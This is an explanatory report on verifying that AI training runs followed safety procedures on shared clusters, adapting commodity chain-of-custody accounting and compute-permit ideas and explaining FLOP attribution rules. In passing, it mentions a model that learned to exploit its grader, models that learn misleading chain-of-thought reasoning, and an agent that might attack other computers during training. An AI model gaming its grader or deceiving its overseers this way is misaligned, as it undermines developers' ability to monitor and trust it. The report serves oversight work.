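# Tracking which AI training runs met safety requirements when compute and data are shared

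## What is shared in AI training, and what a compliance claim asserts

In AI development, a safety procedure is a step that a law, a contract or a developer's own policy requires for a model or its training. Examples include screening the training data, monitoring the model during training and evaluating it before release. A regulator, an auditor or a customer may want evidence that the developer carried out these steps, and whoever checks is usually called the verifier.

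Developers run many jobs on the same chips, use the same datasets for several models and build new models from saved copies of old ones. Some of this work follows the procedure and some does not. This makes the verifier's job harder than it would be if every model had its own chips, data and history. The verifier has to determine which computation, data and models a compliance claim covers, and whether anything is missing from the records.

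### How a model is made

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is one continuous job that adjusts the weights step by step, from a stated starting point to a stated end. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, from which training can continue or branch.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model that starts with random weights learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company pretrained Beam, a model whose weights it has published, on 23.8 trillion tokens using 6,144 chips over 21.9 days. Many developers then add midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and the later,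 narrower stages. Midtraining typically mixes general text with more specialised material such as code and mathematics.

Fine-tuning means further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader (often another model) scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can take more computing than pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for some four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour), compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. About 80% of the reinforcement learning job's resources went to producing attempts, and the rest went to updating weights.

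Models also make training material for other models. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Distillation trains a "student" to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Reflection trained two specialists from a common base, one for coding and similar work with software tools, the other for safety and conversation. The released Beam is a third model, a student that started again from the midtrained checkpoint, learned from text that both specialists had written, and then practised on tasks while one specialist or the other supplied the target for each answer. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with twelve specialists. An auditor who looked only at the run that produced the released weights would miss the teachers that shaped the model's behaviour.

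Much training never produces a released model. Reflection tested changes to its pretraining recipe on a ladder of smaller models, and two versions of the conversational specialist's training failed, one of them collapsing after the model had learned to exploit its grader. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. Its estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending, with wide margins of error. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs' share of actual computation is probably somewhat higher. Even so, a procedure that applied only to final runs would not cover most of this computing.

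### Where sharing arises

Large developers keep their chips in clusters, and software called a scheduler assigns jobs to them. Reflection's scheduler ranks all workloads by priority and stops or moves lower-priority ones when a higher-priority one needs machines. In each rack of 18 machines, the main job gets 16, and the other two run lower-priority work while they serve as spares. During the pretraining run, the cluster was used for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for language-model development, found that most jobs are small but large jobs use most of the chip time. Companies also share compute with each other. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

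Datasets and checkpoints are even easier to share, because using them does not use them up. Reflection trained both specialists on some of the same tool-use tasks. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) represents a model's history as a lineage graph, in which datasets and checkpoints are the nodes and each training or merging step is a link. A checkpoint may have many parents, some from other organisations.

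One could reserve some chips exclusively for compliant work. The main objection is that this would waste capacity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepShare*, studied a university cluster of 219 chips divided into twelve partitions with fixed monthly quotas. Over one week the average compute load was 19.8%, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes to start, longer than the typical short job took to run. Monthly quotas can't adjust to demand that comes in bursts of hours. Their proposed scheduler lends idle quota to other teams and takes it back on demand, and it reached an average compute load of 70.6% in simulations on records of some 27,000 jobs. The gap between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of partitions, because the university cluster also served jobs in order of arrival and never let two jobs share a chip. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) attributes the waste to fragmentation,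 where free chips are scattered in groups that don't fit the waiting jobs. Reserving chips for compliant work would probably make fragmentation worse.

Separate lineages would take even more compute. Reflection would have had to use another 3.2 million chip-hours on pretraining to give each of Beam's two specialists its own base model.

Developers also have a reason to apply a procedure to only some runs, because the procedure itself takes computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute (computation spent on running a model) that it monitors. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After a security incident, the company reviewed its research workloads one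 at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others stayed paused until engineers had upgraded them. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that one large reinforcement-learning run restarted on 28 August while some smaller experiments were still waiting. In this case, compliance could differ from one workload to the next.

### An example cluster

To keep the quantities apart, suppose a developer runs a cluster of 10,000 chips for 90 days. That gives 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours, which the developer divides in its records as follows.

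| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of total | Safety procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: pretraining | 12.0 | 55.6% | followed |
| Run B: reinforcement learning on A's checkpoint | 5.0 | 23.1% | followed |
| Run C: experiments | 2.6 | 12.0% | not followed |
| Synthetic data generation | 1.0 | 4.6% | not a training run |
| Idle time | 0.4 | 1.9% | not applicable |
| Unexplained | 0.6 | 2.8% | unknown |

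Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (a FLOP is a floating-point operation, one elementary step of arithmetic), and the workloads achieve 40% of that peak, a percentage called utilisation. One chip-hour therefore yields 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. Run A uses about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and Run B uses 7.2 × 10^24.

In real training, utilisation can vary widely between stages. Beam's was 21% in steady pretraining and only 7.7% in the part of midtraining that used the longest texts. Runs A and B, which both serve one model, also take 79% of the invented cluster, far above the company-wide shares that Denain and Wu found.

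### Four kinds of claim

A developer that says it "followed the procedure" may mean different things. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists properties that outsiders could verify now or in the near future, including the amount and allocation of compute, the provenance of training data, and compliance with safety evaluation protocols. For the example cluster, it helps to separate claims about a run, compute, data and a checkpoint.

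"We monitored Run B" is a claim about a run, which takes place over time, so the claim can be true of only part of it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mentions such a case at Anthropic. Developers try to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning. In the training of three Anthropic models, the chain of thought was exposed in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. A statement that it was never exposed would have been false, although correct for 92% of the episodes. The claim also needs to specify what the monitoring covered. OpenAI requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and only for models above a certain capability level.

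"We spent 17.0 million chip-hours under the procedure" is a claim about compute, and it does not have to name a model. The same amount is 79% of the cluster's capacity, 83% of the developer's declared use and 87% of the training compute, so a developer can choose the denominator that gives the highest percentage unless the verifier fixes one beforehand. Such claims resemble mass balance, an accounting method that lets certified and uncertified goods mix as long as sales of certified goods do not exceed purchases of them. They also need a rule for counting compute wherever a law takes effect above a FLOP threshold.

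What a claim to have screened training data means depends on what the developer screened for and how much of the data the claim covers. Reflection filtered duplicates, personal information and not-safe-for-work material out of Beam's pretraining corpus, but left filters tailored to individual harms for future models. "We screened the data" is therefore true of Beam, but would mislead a reader who took it to mean screening for those harms. On coverage, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think their methods could check a rule that applies to 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one that applies to all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation.

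An evaluation applies to one checkpoint, meaning one exact set of weights. Further training changes the weights, and the results can change too. In Beam, the rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3%, in relative terms, while the safety specialist went through reinforcement learning, then fell by 4.4% during the final distillation. An evaluation also measures what a model does, regardless of its history, so a checkpoint from Run C might pass every test. A hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of a file, can confirm that a checkpoint has not changed, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that it does not identify the process that produced the checkpoint.

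The easiest way to mislead with such claims is to make one that readers will mistake for another. Suppose the developer fine-tunes Run B's checkpoint on unscreened data without monitoring, evaluates the result, and advertises "an evaluated model, built on monitored training". Every word is true, but readers could assume that the fine-tuning was monitored too. A verifier can limit this by requiring each claim to state which run, chip-hours, dataset or checkpoint it is about, exactly what procedure was applied, and how much of it the procedure covered.

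### Declared and undeclared use

All of these claims concern work that the developer has reported. Baker and colleagues, who write mainly about agreements between states, treat unreported work as a separate problem. In their framework, an organisation with large clusters first declares confidentially which clusters it owns and how it used them, including the model weights, data and training code involved. To show that all use complies with the rules, the verifier must then establish that the declared uses comply and that there are no others.

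A declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe a breach. Entering unmonitored work under Run B would have been a false declaration. The records accurately show Run C as work outside the procedure, which is a breach only if the rules required the procedure for experiments. A verifier would look for undeclared use of a known cluster in the 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours. Undeclared use may also take place on a cluster the verifier doesn't know about, and examining these 21.6 million chip-hours could not reveal it.

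The unexplained amount equals about 278 chips for the full 90 days, or the entire cluster for two and a half days. Baker and colleagues target activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so this amount falls below their target. It may be innocent. Reflection lost 23% of its pretraining time to failures, restarts, repeated steps and other uses of the cluster, and a developer with poorer logs might be unable to account for such hours. But the unexplained amount is also nearly a fifth of the chip time that Beam's whole pretraining took. Small violations in different places can also combine into a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each part of the check.

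They also expect a developer with something to hide to target the weakest part of the check, so excellent evidence about Runs A and B cannot make up for poor evidence about the rest. For example, the developer might relabel some of Run C as idle time. But the number of chips and days fixes the total hours, so any hours removed from one line of the table must be added to another, where the verifier can ask about them.

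A verifier can check some claims with only part of this framework. To confirm that the developer monitored Run B, the verifier needs good evidence about Run B and can ignore the 0.6 million chip-hours. A claim that the developer did no unmonitored reinforcement learning is much harder to support, because it covers every chip-hour the developer had, on this cluster or any other.

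## Chain-of-custody models for mixed goods, and how far they fit AI training

Chain-of-custody models are rules for what a seller may claim about goods that have been mixed. Standards bodies wrote them because buyers want to know what they are paying for, even though certified and uncertified palm oil often share tanks and wind and coal power travel along the same lines. A developer that runs monitored and unmonitored jobs on the same cluster could borrow these rules, though some fit AI training much better than others.

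The main standard is *Chain of custody* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers materials and products but excludes services as final outputs. A published checkpoint is arguably a product, while access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. ISO also forbids companies from making claims about their goods based on the standard alone. A chain of custody only carries a characteristic forward from one step to the next, so someone must first show that the farm was organic or, in this case, that the developer monitored Run A.

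No published scheme appears to apply mass balance to AI safety compliance. The nearest technical proposals work job by job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue receipts for individual workloads, and a receipt could show that a deployed model had passed a check on its training. Baker and colleagues propose attaching an amount of chip time to each certificate, so that a verifier can compare the sum with the cluster's total. Neither proposal lets a developer transfer credit for a compliant job to a different model. The approach below therefore extrapolates from commodity rules, and no developer has yet tried it.

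### The six models

ISEAL, an alliance of sustainability standards schemes, defines six models in its *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions Guidance* (2025). It first issued the guidance in 2016 and added controlled blending and controlled mass balance in the 2025 revision. The ISO standard lists the same models except controlled mass balance. In the table below, the middle column follows the summary in *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, part of the UN Transparency Protocol (UNTP), a draft specification for digital supply-chain records. The right-hand column gives wording that a developer could truthfully use about a checkpoint.

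| Model | Rule for physical goods | Truthful claim about a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | One source, kept apart throughout | "This checkpoint came from Run A and then Run B. We followed the procedure in both." |
| Segregation | Certified goods from several sources may mix, but never with uncertified goods | "All the training behind this checkpoint followed the procedure." |
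| Controlled blending | Certified and uncertified goods mix in a known, fixed proportion | "We had screened 70% of the data in every batch that trained this checkpoint." |
| Mass balance | Goods mix freely, and certified sales may not exceed certified purchases | "We ran enough chip-hours under the procedure to cover this checkpoint. They may have trained other models." |
| Controlled mass balance | As mass balance, but every input meets a baseline | "All our runs met the baseline. We also ran enough chip-hours under the full procedure to cover this checkpoint, perhaps for other models." |
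| Book and claim | Credits trade separately from the goods | "We bought credits for compliant chip-hours, which another company may have run." |

Run B's checkpoint could qualify for the identity-preservation claim if its whole lineage is on record. If Run B was trained on the cluster's synthetic data, the developer would also have to name the model that generated the data. A segregation claim doesn't require naming each source. It would suit a student model with several teachers, perhaps from different companies, if the procedure had been followed for all of them. A single round of unmonitored fine-tuning would rule out both claims.

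Controlled blending fits data better than compute. ISO's example is a fruit juice in which every container holds half apple and half pear. Training software can do something similar by drawing each batch from screened and unscreened datasets in a set ratio, though even a small amount of bad data can have a large effect. For compute, an accurate percentage can still mislead. Suppose the developer trains Run B's checkpoint for another million chip-hours without monitoring. Then 17.0 of 18.0 million chip-hours, or 94%, followed the procedure. But the other 6% came last, and late training can undo what earlier training established. Beam's final distillation, for example, undid some of its refusals.

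In controlled mass balance, all inputs have certain attributes, whether or not they are certified. ISEAL's *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025) gives compliance with specified requirements as the usual attribute. On an AI cluster, the scheduler could refuse to start any job without basic logging and data checks, and the developer could then apply fuller monitoring to only some runs. The claim that a model met the basic requirements would be true of each individual model, which makes controlled mass balance more useful for AI than ordinary mass balance. In the example cluster, though, the developer could not honestly make this claim for all its runs, because it can't say what happened in the 0.6 million unexplained chip-hours.

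Book and claim has the weakest link between the claim and the goods. A developer might buy credits from a company that had monitored more training than it needed to. The developer could then attach a claim to any checkpoint, including one trained with no safeguards, as long as the claim described the credit purchase.

In UNTP, the chain-of-custody model is a property of the claim, so one factory can use several models. For example, a mill may keep organic cotton apart from conventional cotton and use segregation for its organic claim. If it mixes organic bales from farms with different water footprints, it would use mass balance for its water claim. Run B could likewise support a segregation claim about monitoring and a mass balance claim about electricity.

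ISO lets a company use its supplier's chain-of-custody model or switch to one with a weaker physical link, but not a stronger one. So a startup that fine-tuned a checkpoint sold under mass balance could not describe the result as wholly compliant, however careful its own work was.

### Boundaries, averages and credits

ISO requires a company that balances an account to fix the geographical area and balancing period it covers. The period should be as short as possible and may not exceed the interval between evaluations, which is a year at most. A year is a long time in AI training, and a developer with a twelve-month period could monitor every run until June, monitor nothing afterwards, and still have a balanced account in December. It could not claim credit in the first half of the year for monitoring planned for the second, because ISO forbids overdrafts.

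Widening the area has a similar effect. In *Securing robust Environmental Product Declarations for construction materials* (2025), the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) objects that companies can move credits between sites, even ones that make completely different products. A developer with a second cluster full of small, well-monitored jobs could use surplus credits from those jobs to cover an unmonitored frontier run elsewhere. A verifier could prevent this by limiting the boundary to a single cluster and a single run, but that would leave little of mass balance.

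The standard now has a separate part on mass balance, ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), with requirements on boundaries, conversion factors and double counting. According to its introduction, differences in companies' choices may confuse buyers and make the mass balance model less credible.

ISO describes two ways to allocate the certified share. With the rolling average method, all outputs in a period carry the same average. In the example cluster, the models from Run B and Run C would both carry a label of 79%, although the true figures are 100% for Run B and 0% for Run C.

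The credit method gives the company more freedom. It keeps an account, which in its simplest form works as follows:

new balance = old balance + (certified input × conversion factor) − output sold as certified

The company can assign the credit to whichever outputs it chooses, up to the balance. In the example, the account opens at zero and receives 17.0 million chip-hours. If the conversion factor is 1, the developer can withdraw 2.6 million to give Run C's model a 100% label, which leaves 14.4 million. The developer then has too little credit to cover the model from Runs A and B fully, but this does not matter to the developer if that model never needed a label, perhaps because it stays inside the company.

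A conversion factor accounts for what a process loses or changes. In ISO's example, a plant needs 1.25 tonnes of refined fat to make a tonne of ethylene, so the factor is 0.8. For training, the obvious conversion is from chip-hours to FLOP, and the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose Run C's experiments achieved a utilisation of 20%, half that of Runs A and B. Its 2.6 million chip-hours would then amount to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which the compliant runs produce in 1.3 million chip-hours. Keeping the account in FLOP rather than chip-hours would therefore halve the number of compliant chip-hours the developer needs to label Run C's model. ISO requires conversion factors to be accurate and justifiable but lets the company determine them. A verifier of training claims would do better to choose the unit than to leave that choice to the developer.

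Double counting is harder to define for models than for oil. ISO requires sellers of book-and-claim credits to cancel each credit once someone has redeemed it. Under the part of the standard that covers book-and-claim, ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a certificate gives its owner the unique right to make a claim, and the owner retires the certificate on using it. These rules assume that a good runs out. A tonne of palm oil leaves the tank once, but Run A's checkpoint can be the starting point for a hundred models. If each of them withdrew Run A's 12.0 million chip-hours, the withdrawals would total 1.2 billion, from an account that holds 17.0 million. This is double counting under mass balance, but under identity preservation all hundred claims would be true, because every model descends from Run A.

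### When a label can move between models

Whether the label on Run C's model does harm depends on the attribute it describes. Suppose first that the label is about electricity, and that wind farms supplied 79% of the cluster's power. The developer assigns the wind power to Run C and advertises a model trained entirely on renewable energy. The cluster's emissions are the same however the developer allocates the power. Wind power is fungible in this sense, meaning that one unit can stand in for another. As long as the developer counts each unit once, a customer who wants to support wind power gets what the developer advertised.

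Now suppose the claim is about monitoring meant to catch models that learn to exploit their graders. Run C's model may have learned to do this without anyone noticing. The developer can't detect it by carefully observing Run B, and a customer who deploys Run C's model bears the risk regardless of what the account records for the cluster as a whole.

In ISO's terms, one customer has a market-based expectation, that the market as a whole delivers the characteristic, and the other has an item-based expectation, that the item received has it. According to ISO, mass balance and book and claim satisfy only market-based expectations, so claims that rely on them need careful wording. Palm oil companies that use mass balance have agreed on "This product contributes to the production of certified sustainable palm oil", which makes no promise about the oil in the bottle. An equivalent for Run C's model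 would be "this model's developer contributes to monitored training", but few people who want a safe model would pay much for that assurance.

Some safety procedures fall between these two cases. A developer may monitor training partly to stop an AI agent from attacking other computers during the run. That danger ends with the run and falls on outsiders, so a regulator might reasonably care about the total number of unmonitored hours across a company. The hours are only roughly interchangeable, though, because an hour of reinforcement learning on a highly capable model is probably more dangerous than an hour of a small experiment. A company-wide figure of 79% would give some information about this risk, but a developer could improve the figure by monitoring the harmless jobs first.

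Critics of mass balance in other industries object to the same freedom of allocation. ECOS complains that if every product from a factory contains 10% recycled material, the credit method lets the manufacturer sell a tenth of them as 100% recycled. It also cites a survey of 26 large brands in which four in five thought a product sold as 100% recycled should be made entirely from former waste, and only one brand accepted the credit method as a basis for that claim. The survey is small and concerns materials, but customers who read that a developer trained a model under a safety procedure would probably take it just as literally.

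Regulators have sometimes rejected the credit and mass balance methods too. France's programme for environmental declarations on building products has banned the credit method since 2022. The guidance on the EU's deforestation law, which ECOS quotes, rules out mass balance because mixing cannot guarantee that the goods on sale are deforestation-free. The lawmakers wanted assurance about each shipment, and a rule against deploying unevaluated models would need the same kind of assurance about each checkpoint.

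Manufacturers have a serious argument for mass balance, which lets them start with a small amount of certified material in an existing plant instead of building a second one. ISO recommends the model when nobody can tell which outputs came from which inputs. But jobs on a shared cluster remain distinct, because the scheduler tracks which chips each job used and for how long. A developer can therefore keep separate records for Runs B and C even if they used the same machines on the same day. For claims about runs, good logs make segregation possible without separate chips.

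Training blends its inputs irreversibly, because screened and unscreened data shape the same weights. An auditor can't separate the two afterwards, much as a refiner can't separate mixed oil. Mass balance doesn't help either, because a model's safety may depend on which data that particular model was trained on.

### Volume inflation and substitution

All the allocations so far relied on accurate records. UNTP distinguishes two ways of cheating. Volume inflation means selling more as certified than the certified inputs can support. Substitution, or contamination, means slipping ineligible material into a supply that the seller describes as certified.

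Volume reconciliation, which compares quantities in with quantities out after allowing for waste, can catch the first. If the developer of the example cluster claimed compliance for all 19.6 million chip-hours of its training, a verifier who added up the claims would find 2.6 million more than the 17.0 million that followed the procedure. UNTP applies this check to every model except book and claim. For example, a mill that takes in 40 tonnes of certified cotton and sells 60 tonnes of certified fabric has broken the rules of both segregation and mass balance.

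Substitution does not change the totals. Suppose the developer switched off the monitor for 1.0 million of Run B's 5.0 million chip-hours and recorded them as monitored. Every line in the cluster's table would stay the same, so the total would still be 21.6 million. Reconciliation would not detect the substitution, because the only false entry would be the description of those chip-hours as monitored.

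UNTP relies on input and output thresholds, plausible yields and physical tests to detect substitution. Something like a yield check may be possible for monitoring, because monitoring uses computation. Suppose that 80% of Run B's chip-hours went to producing attempts, as in Beam's reinforcement learning, and that the monitor needed an additional 20% of that amount, OpenAI's figure for its own system. Then 4.0 million chip-hours of attempts should come with about 0.8 million chip-hours of monitoring. If the monitor was off for a fifth of the run, the logged total would be only 0.64 million. A developer could hide the gap by running the monitor on old attempts, but it would still use most of the computation that compliance requires.

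Tests of a finished model are a weaker counterpart to physical tests of goods. A laboratory can confirm that a fabric is 100% cotton, but that test doesn't show whether the cotton is organic. ISO distinguishes production characteristics that alter the product, such as cooking food at a low temperature, from those that normally don't, such as the absence of child labour. Data screening belongs with the first kind because it changes what the model learns, so tests of the finished model might sometimes reveal that a developer skipped it. Monitoring that only observes a run doesn't change the weights, so the verifier depends on evidence from the time of the run.

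UNTP also advises sellers to state how much of their material they could not trace. Following this advice, the developer of the example cluster would report the 2.8% of unexplained chip-hours alongside its 79%.

### Cases from the renewable fuel market

Labels with a market price attract fraud, and American biofuel credits are a well-documented case. Under the federal Renewable Fuel Standard, producers generate credits for the fuel they make and can sell them. Tax credits are also available.

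Christopher Burdett, who owned a small biofuel producer in Florida, went to prison for fraud. According to the IRS's *Florida man pleads guilty to biofuel fraud conspiracy*, the company vastly overstated the number of gallons it produced. When auditors asked for more information, Burdett and the general manager gave them false information about production and customers. The scheme generated over $7 million in fraudulent fuel credits and involved claims for over $6 million in tax credits, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison for Biofuel Fraud*. Burdett also had to pay about $2.9 million in restitution.

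Reconciliation is supposed to catch this kind of fraud, but it works only if at least one of the figures is reliable. A company that invents its production volume can issue matching credits, and its books will balance. Similarly, a developer that overstated both its cluster size and its compliant chip-hours could pass a check that used only its own numbers.

The largest case involved a Utah biodiesel company, Washakie Renewable Energy. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the conspirators fraudulently claimed more than $1 billion in tax credits between 2010 and 2018, and the tax authority paid out more than $511 million. A jury convicted a California businessman, who received 40 years in prison. The Justice Department's *Jury Finds Los Angeles Businessman Guilty in $1 Billion Biodiesel Tax Fraud* records that four members of the family behind the company had already pleaded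 guilty. They received between six and 18 years. Severe penalties didn't prevent eight years of claims. If a compliance label decided whether a developer could sell a leading model, it could be worth more than all of Washakie's credits.

Double counting can happen at a large, well-resourced company too. Between January and August 2022, Chevron generated over 2.2 million credits for renewable diesel that had already been used to generate credits. Chevron disclosed this itself in June 2023, after selling the credits to other companies. It later settled with the Justice Department, agreeing to a civil penalty of just over $1 million, and it retired credits worth about $3.6 million.

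Retiring credits was a sensible remedy because fuel credits are interchangeable, so removing the excess restores the correct total. The same remedy would not work for a model with a false monitoring label. Cancelling 2.6 million chip-hours of credit elsewhere would correct the developer's account but would not make Run C's model any safer. The developer would have to withdraw the model, retrain it or find other evidence about how it behaves.

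### Signatures from both sides

UNTP's easiest defence against invented quantities is to have both parties sign each transfer. The supplier signs for what it sent and the buyer for what it received, and both records carry the same shipment identifier and quantity. A company can't change its recorded inputs on its own, because another company holds a matching record. It would need an accomplice, whose records would also have to match those of the accomplice's own customers. Burdett would have found it much harder to lie about customers if the auditors could have asked for records signed by those customers.

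For AI, the most natural transfer to sign is the sale of chip time. If the example developer rents its cluster, the cloud provider would sign for 21.6 million chip-hours delivered, and the developer would sign for the same number received. The developer could then no longer hide Run C by claiming to have rented only 19.0 million. The same method would work when one company passes a dataset or a checkpoint to another, with a hash of the file in place of the weight of a shipment. The two companies could also agree on a long random identifier for the transfer, so that an auditor with both sets of records could match them, but anyone with only one set would learn nothing about the trading partner.

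The method has two weaknesses. A signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have given someone else a contradictory version. Also, a developer that owns its chips has no supplier to sign for the chip-hours, and a form signed by two of its own departments would add little. UNTP suggests supporting such accounts with evidence from parties that have no stake in the claim, such as weighbridge operators and utilities. For a data centre, the electricity company is an obvious candidate.

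Small exaggerations can also survive without collusion. UNTP gives the hypothetical example of a thousand facilities that each over-claim by 2% and pass their own audits. It proposes adding up all the claims and comparing the total with independent figures, such as national production statistics. This check would work poorly for compliant chip-hours. If the example developer overstated its 17.0 million by 2%, the extra 0.34 million would raise its compliant share from 79% to 80%, and the total would still be far below what its chips could have produced. Comparing claims with chip sales can expose a developer that claims more hours than its chips could produce, but not one that relabels non-compliant hours as compliant, because its chips did produce those hours.

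### Tradable compute permits

The AI proposal closest to a market in such claims borrows from carbon trading. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, sets it out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The World Economic Forum published the piece in February 2026, but the views are Christoph's, not the Forum's. He suggests that a regulator use compute thresholds and signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and cap the total compute available for them. Developers would need permits, measured in units of compute, and could trade them.

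The number of permits a developer needs would depend on risk. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computation. The article gives no values, so the multipliers here are illustrative. Runs A and B together use about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would need permits for 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, and for 3.7 × 10^25 with a multiplier of 1.5. If permits were expensive, the difference could pay for a good deal of monitoring. Enforcement would rely on random audits and escalating penalties, intended to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

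Unlike a book-and-claim credit, which lets its owner claim that compliant work took place somewhere, a compute permit only lets its owner run a certain amount of training. Buying one would not justify any claim about the resulting checkpoint, so the proposal avoids the problem of Run C's label. However, it would let a developer with a poor evaluation buy extra permits and continue training instead of improving its safeguards. That is acceptable if the regulator mainly wants to limit total risk. A regulator that considers some safeguards essential would have to require them separately, much as controlled mass balance sets a baseline for every input.

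Christoph acknowledges other limits. Compute is not itself a harm, so permits would be used alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Regulators would struggle to define high-stakes runs, and developers might split their workloads to stay below the thresholds. Monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Carbon markets also took years to calibrate. The EU issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, although emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. Christoph compares the remaining difficulties to those of bank regulation, where capital requirements also depend on measures of risk that banks have reason to manipulate.

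Another proposal would require permits before the chips exist. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots and sell tradable permits to build them. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on existing chips, particularly if inspectors watched the industrial zones closely. But a permit to build a chip places no condition on its later use, so developers with identical permits could differ completely in how much of their training they monitor.

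## Deciding which computation is charged to which model

Applying a threshold or permit measured in FLOP requires knowing how much computation went into a model. Attribution means deciding which models a given piece of computation counts toward. The total for the model from Run B depends on whether the developer starts counting at Run A or Run B. It also depends on how the developer counts synthetic data, teacher models and repeated operations, and existing rules and proposals disagree about these.

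The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Providers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to calculate the total. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not the rules for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold may change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities.

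### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

For the example cluster, this gave about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Run A and 7.2 × 10^24 for Run B. Run B alone falls below the EU threshold, but it started from Run A's checkpoint, and the two runs together used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

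In the EU, the developer is not allowed to report the lower figure. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of a large pretraining run as development of the same model. If a model starts from existing weights, its total must also include the computation that produced them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, similarly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The example model would reach about a quarter of that threshold.

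The parameter-based method starts from the model's design instead. For a dense model, in which every parameter (roughly, every weight) helps to process every token, the usual approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, needs about four more operations per parameter. If Run A trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 14.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.44 × 10^13), or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the hardware-based figure. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only their active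 parameters.

The approximation leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared the approximation with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The approximation gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

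Reinforcement learning needs more care, because the formula covers only the tokens used to update the weights. Generating each attempt takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues discuss an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. The study would include the self-play, because the games depended on the program's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

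The attempts in Run B would count for the same reason. If they take up 80% of the run, as in Beam's reinforcement learning, leaving them out could bring a model's total below a threshold. Suppose Run B had followed a smaller pretraining run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the attempts and 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP without them, assuming equal utilisation throughout.

Utilisation is the main source of error in the hardware-based formula. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. A chip working at 40% of its peak (its hardware FLOP utilisation) then spends only 30% of its peak on unique operations (its model FLOP utilisation). If the example cluster's 40% included such repeats, Run A would come to 1.3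 × 10^25 FLOP under rules that exclude them.

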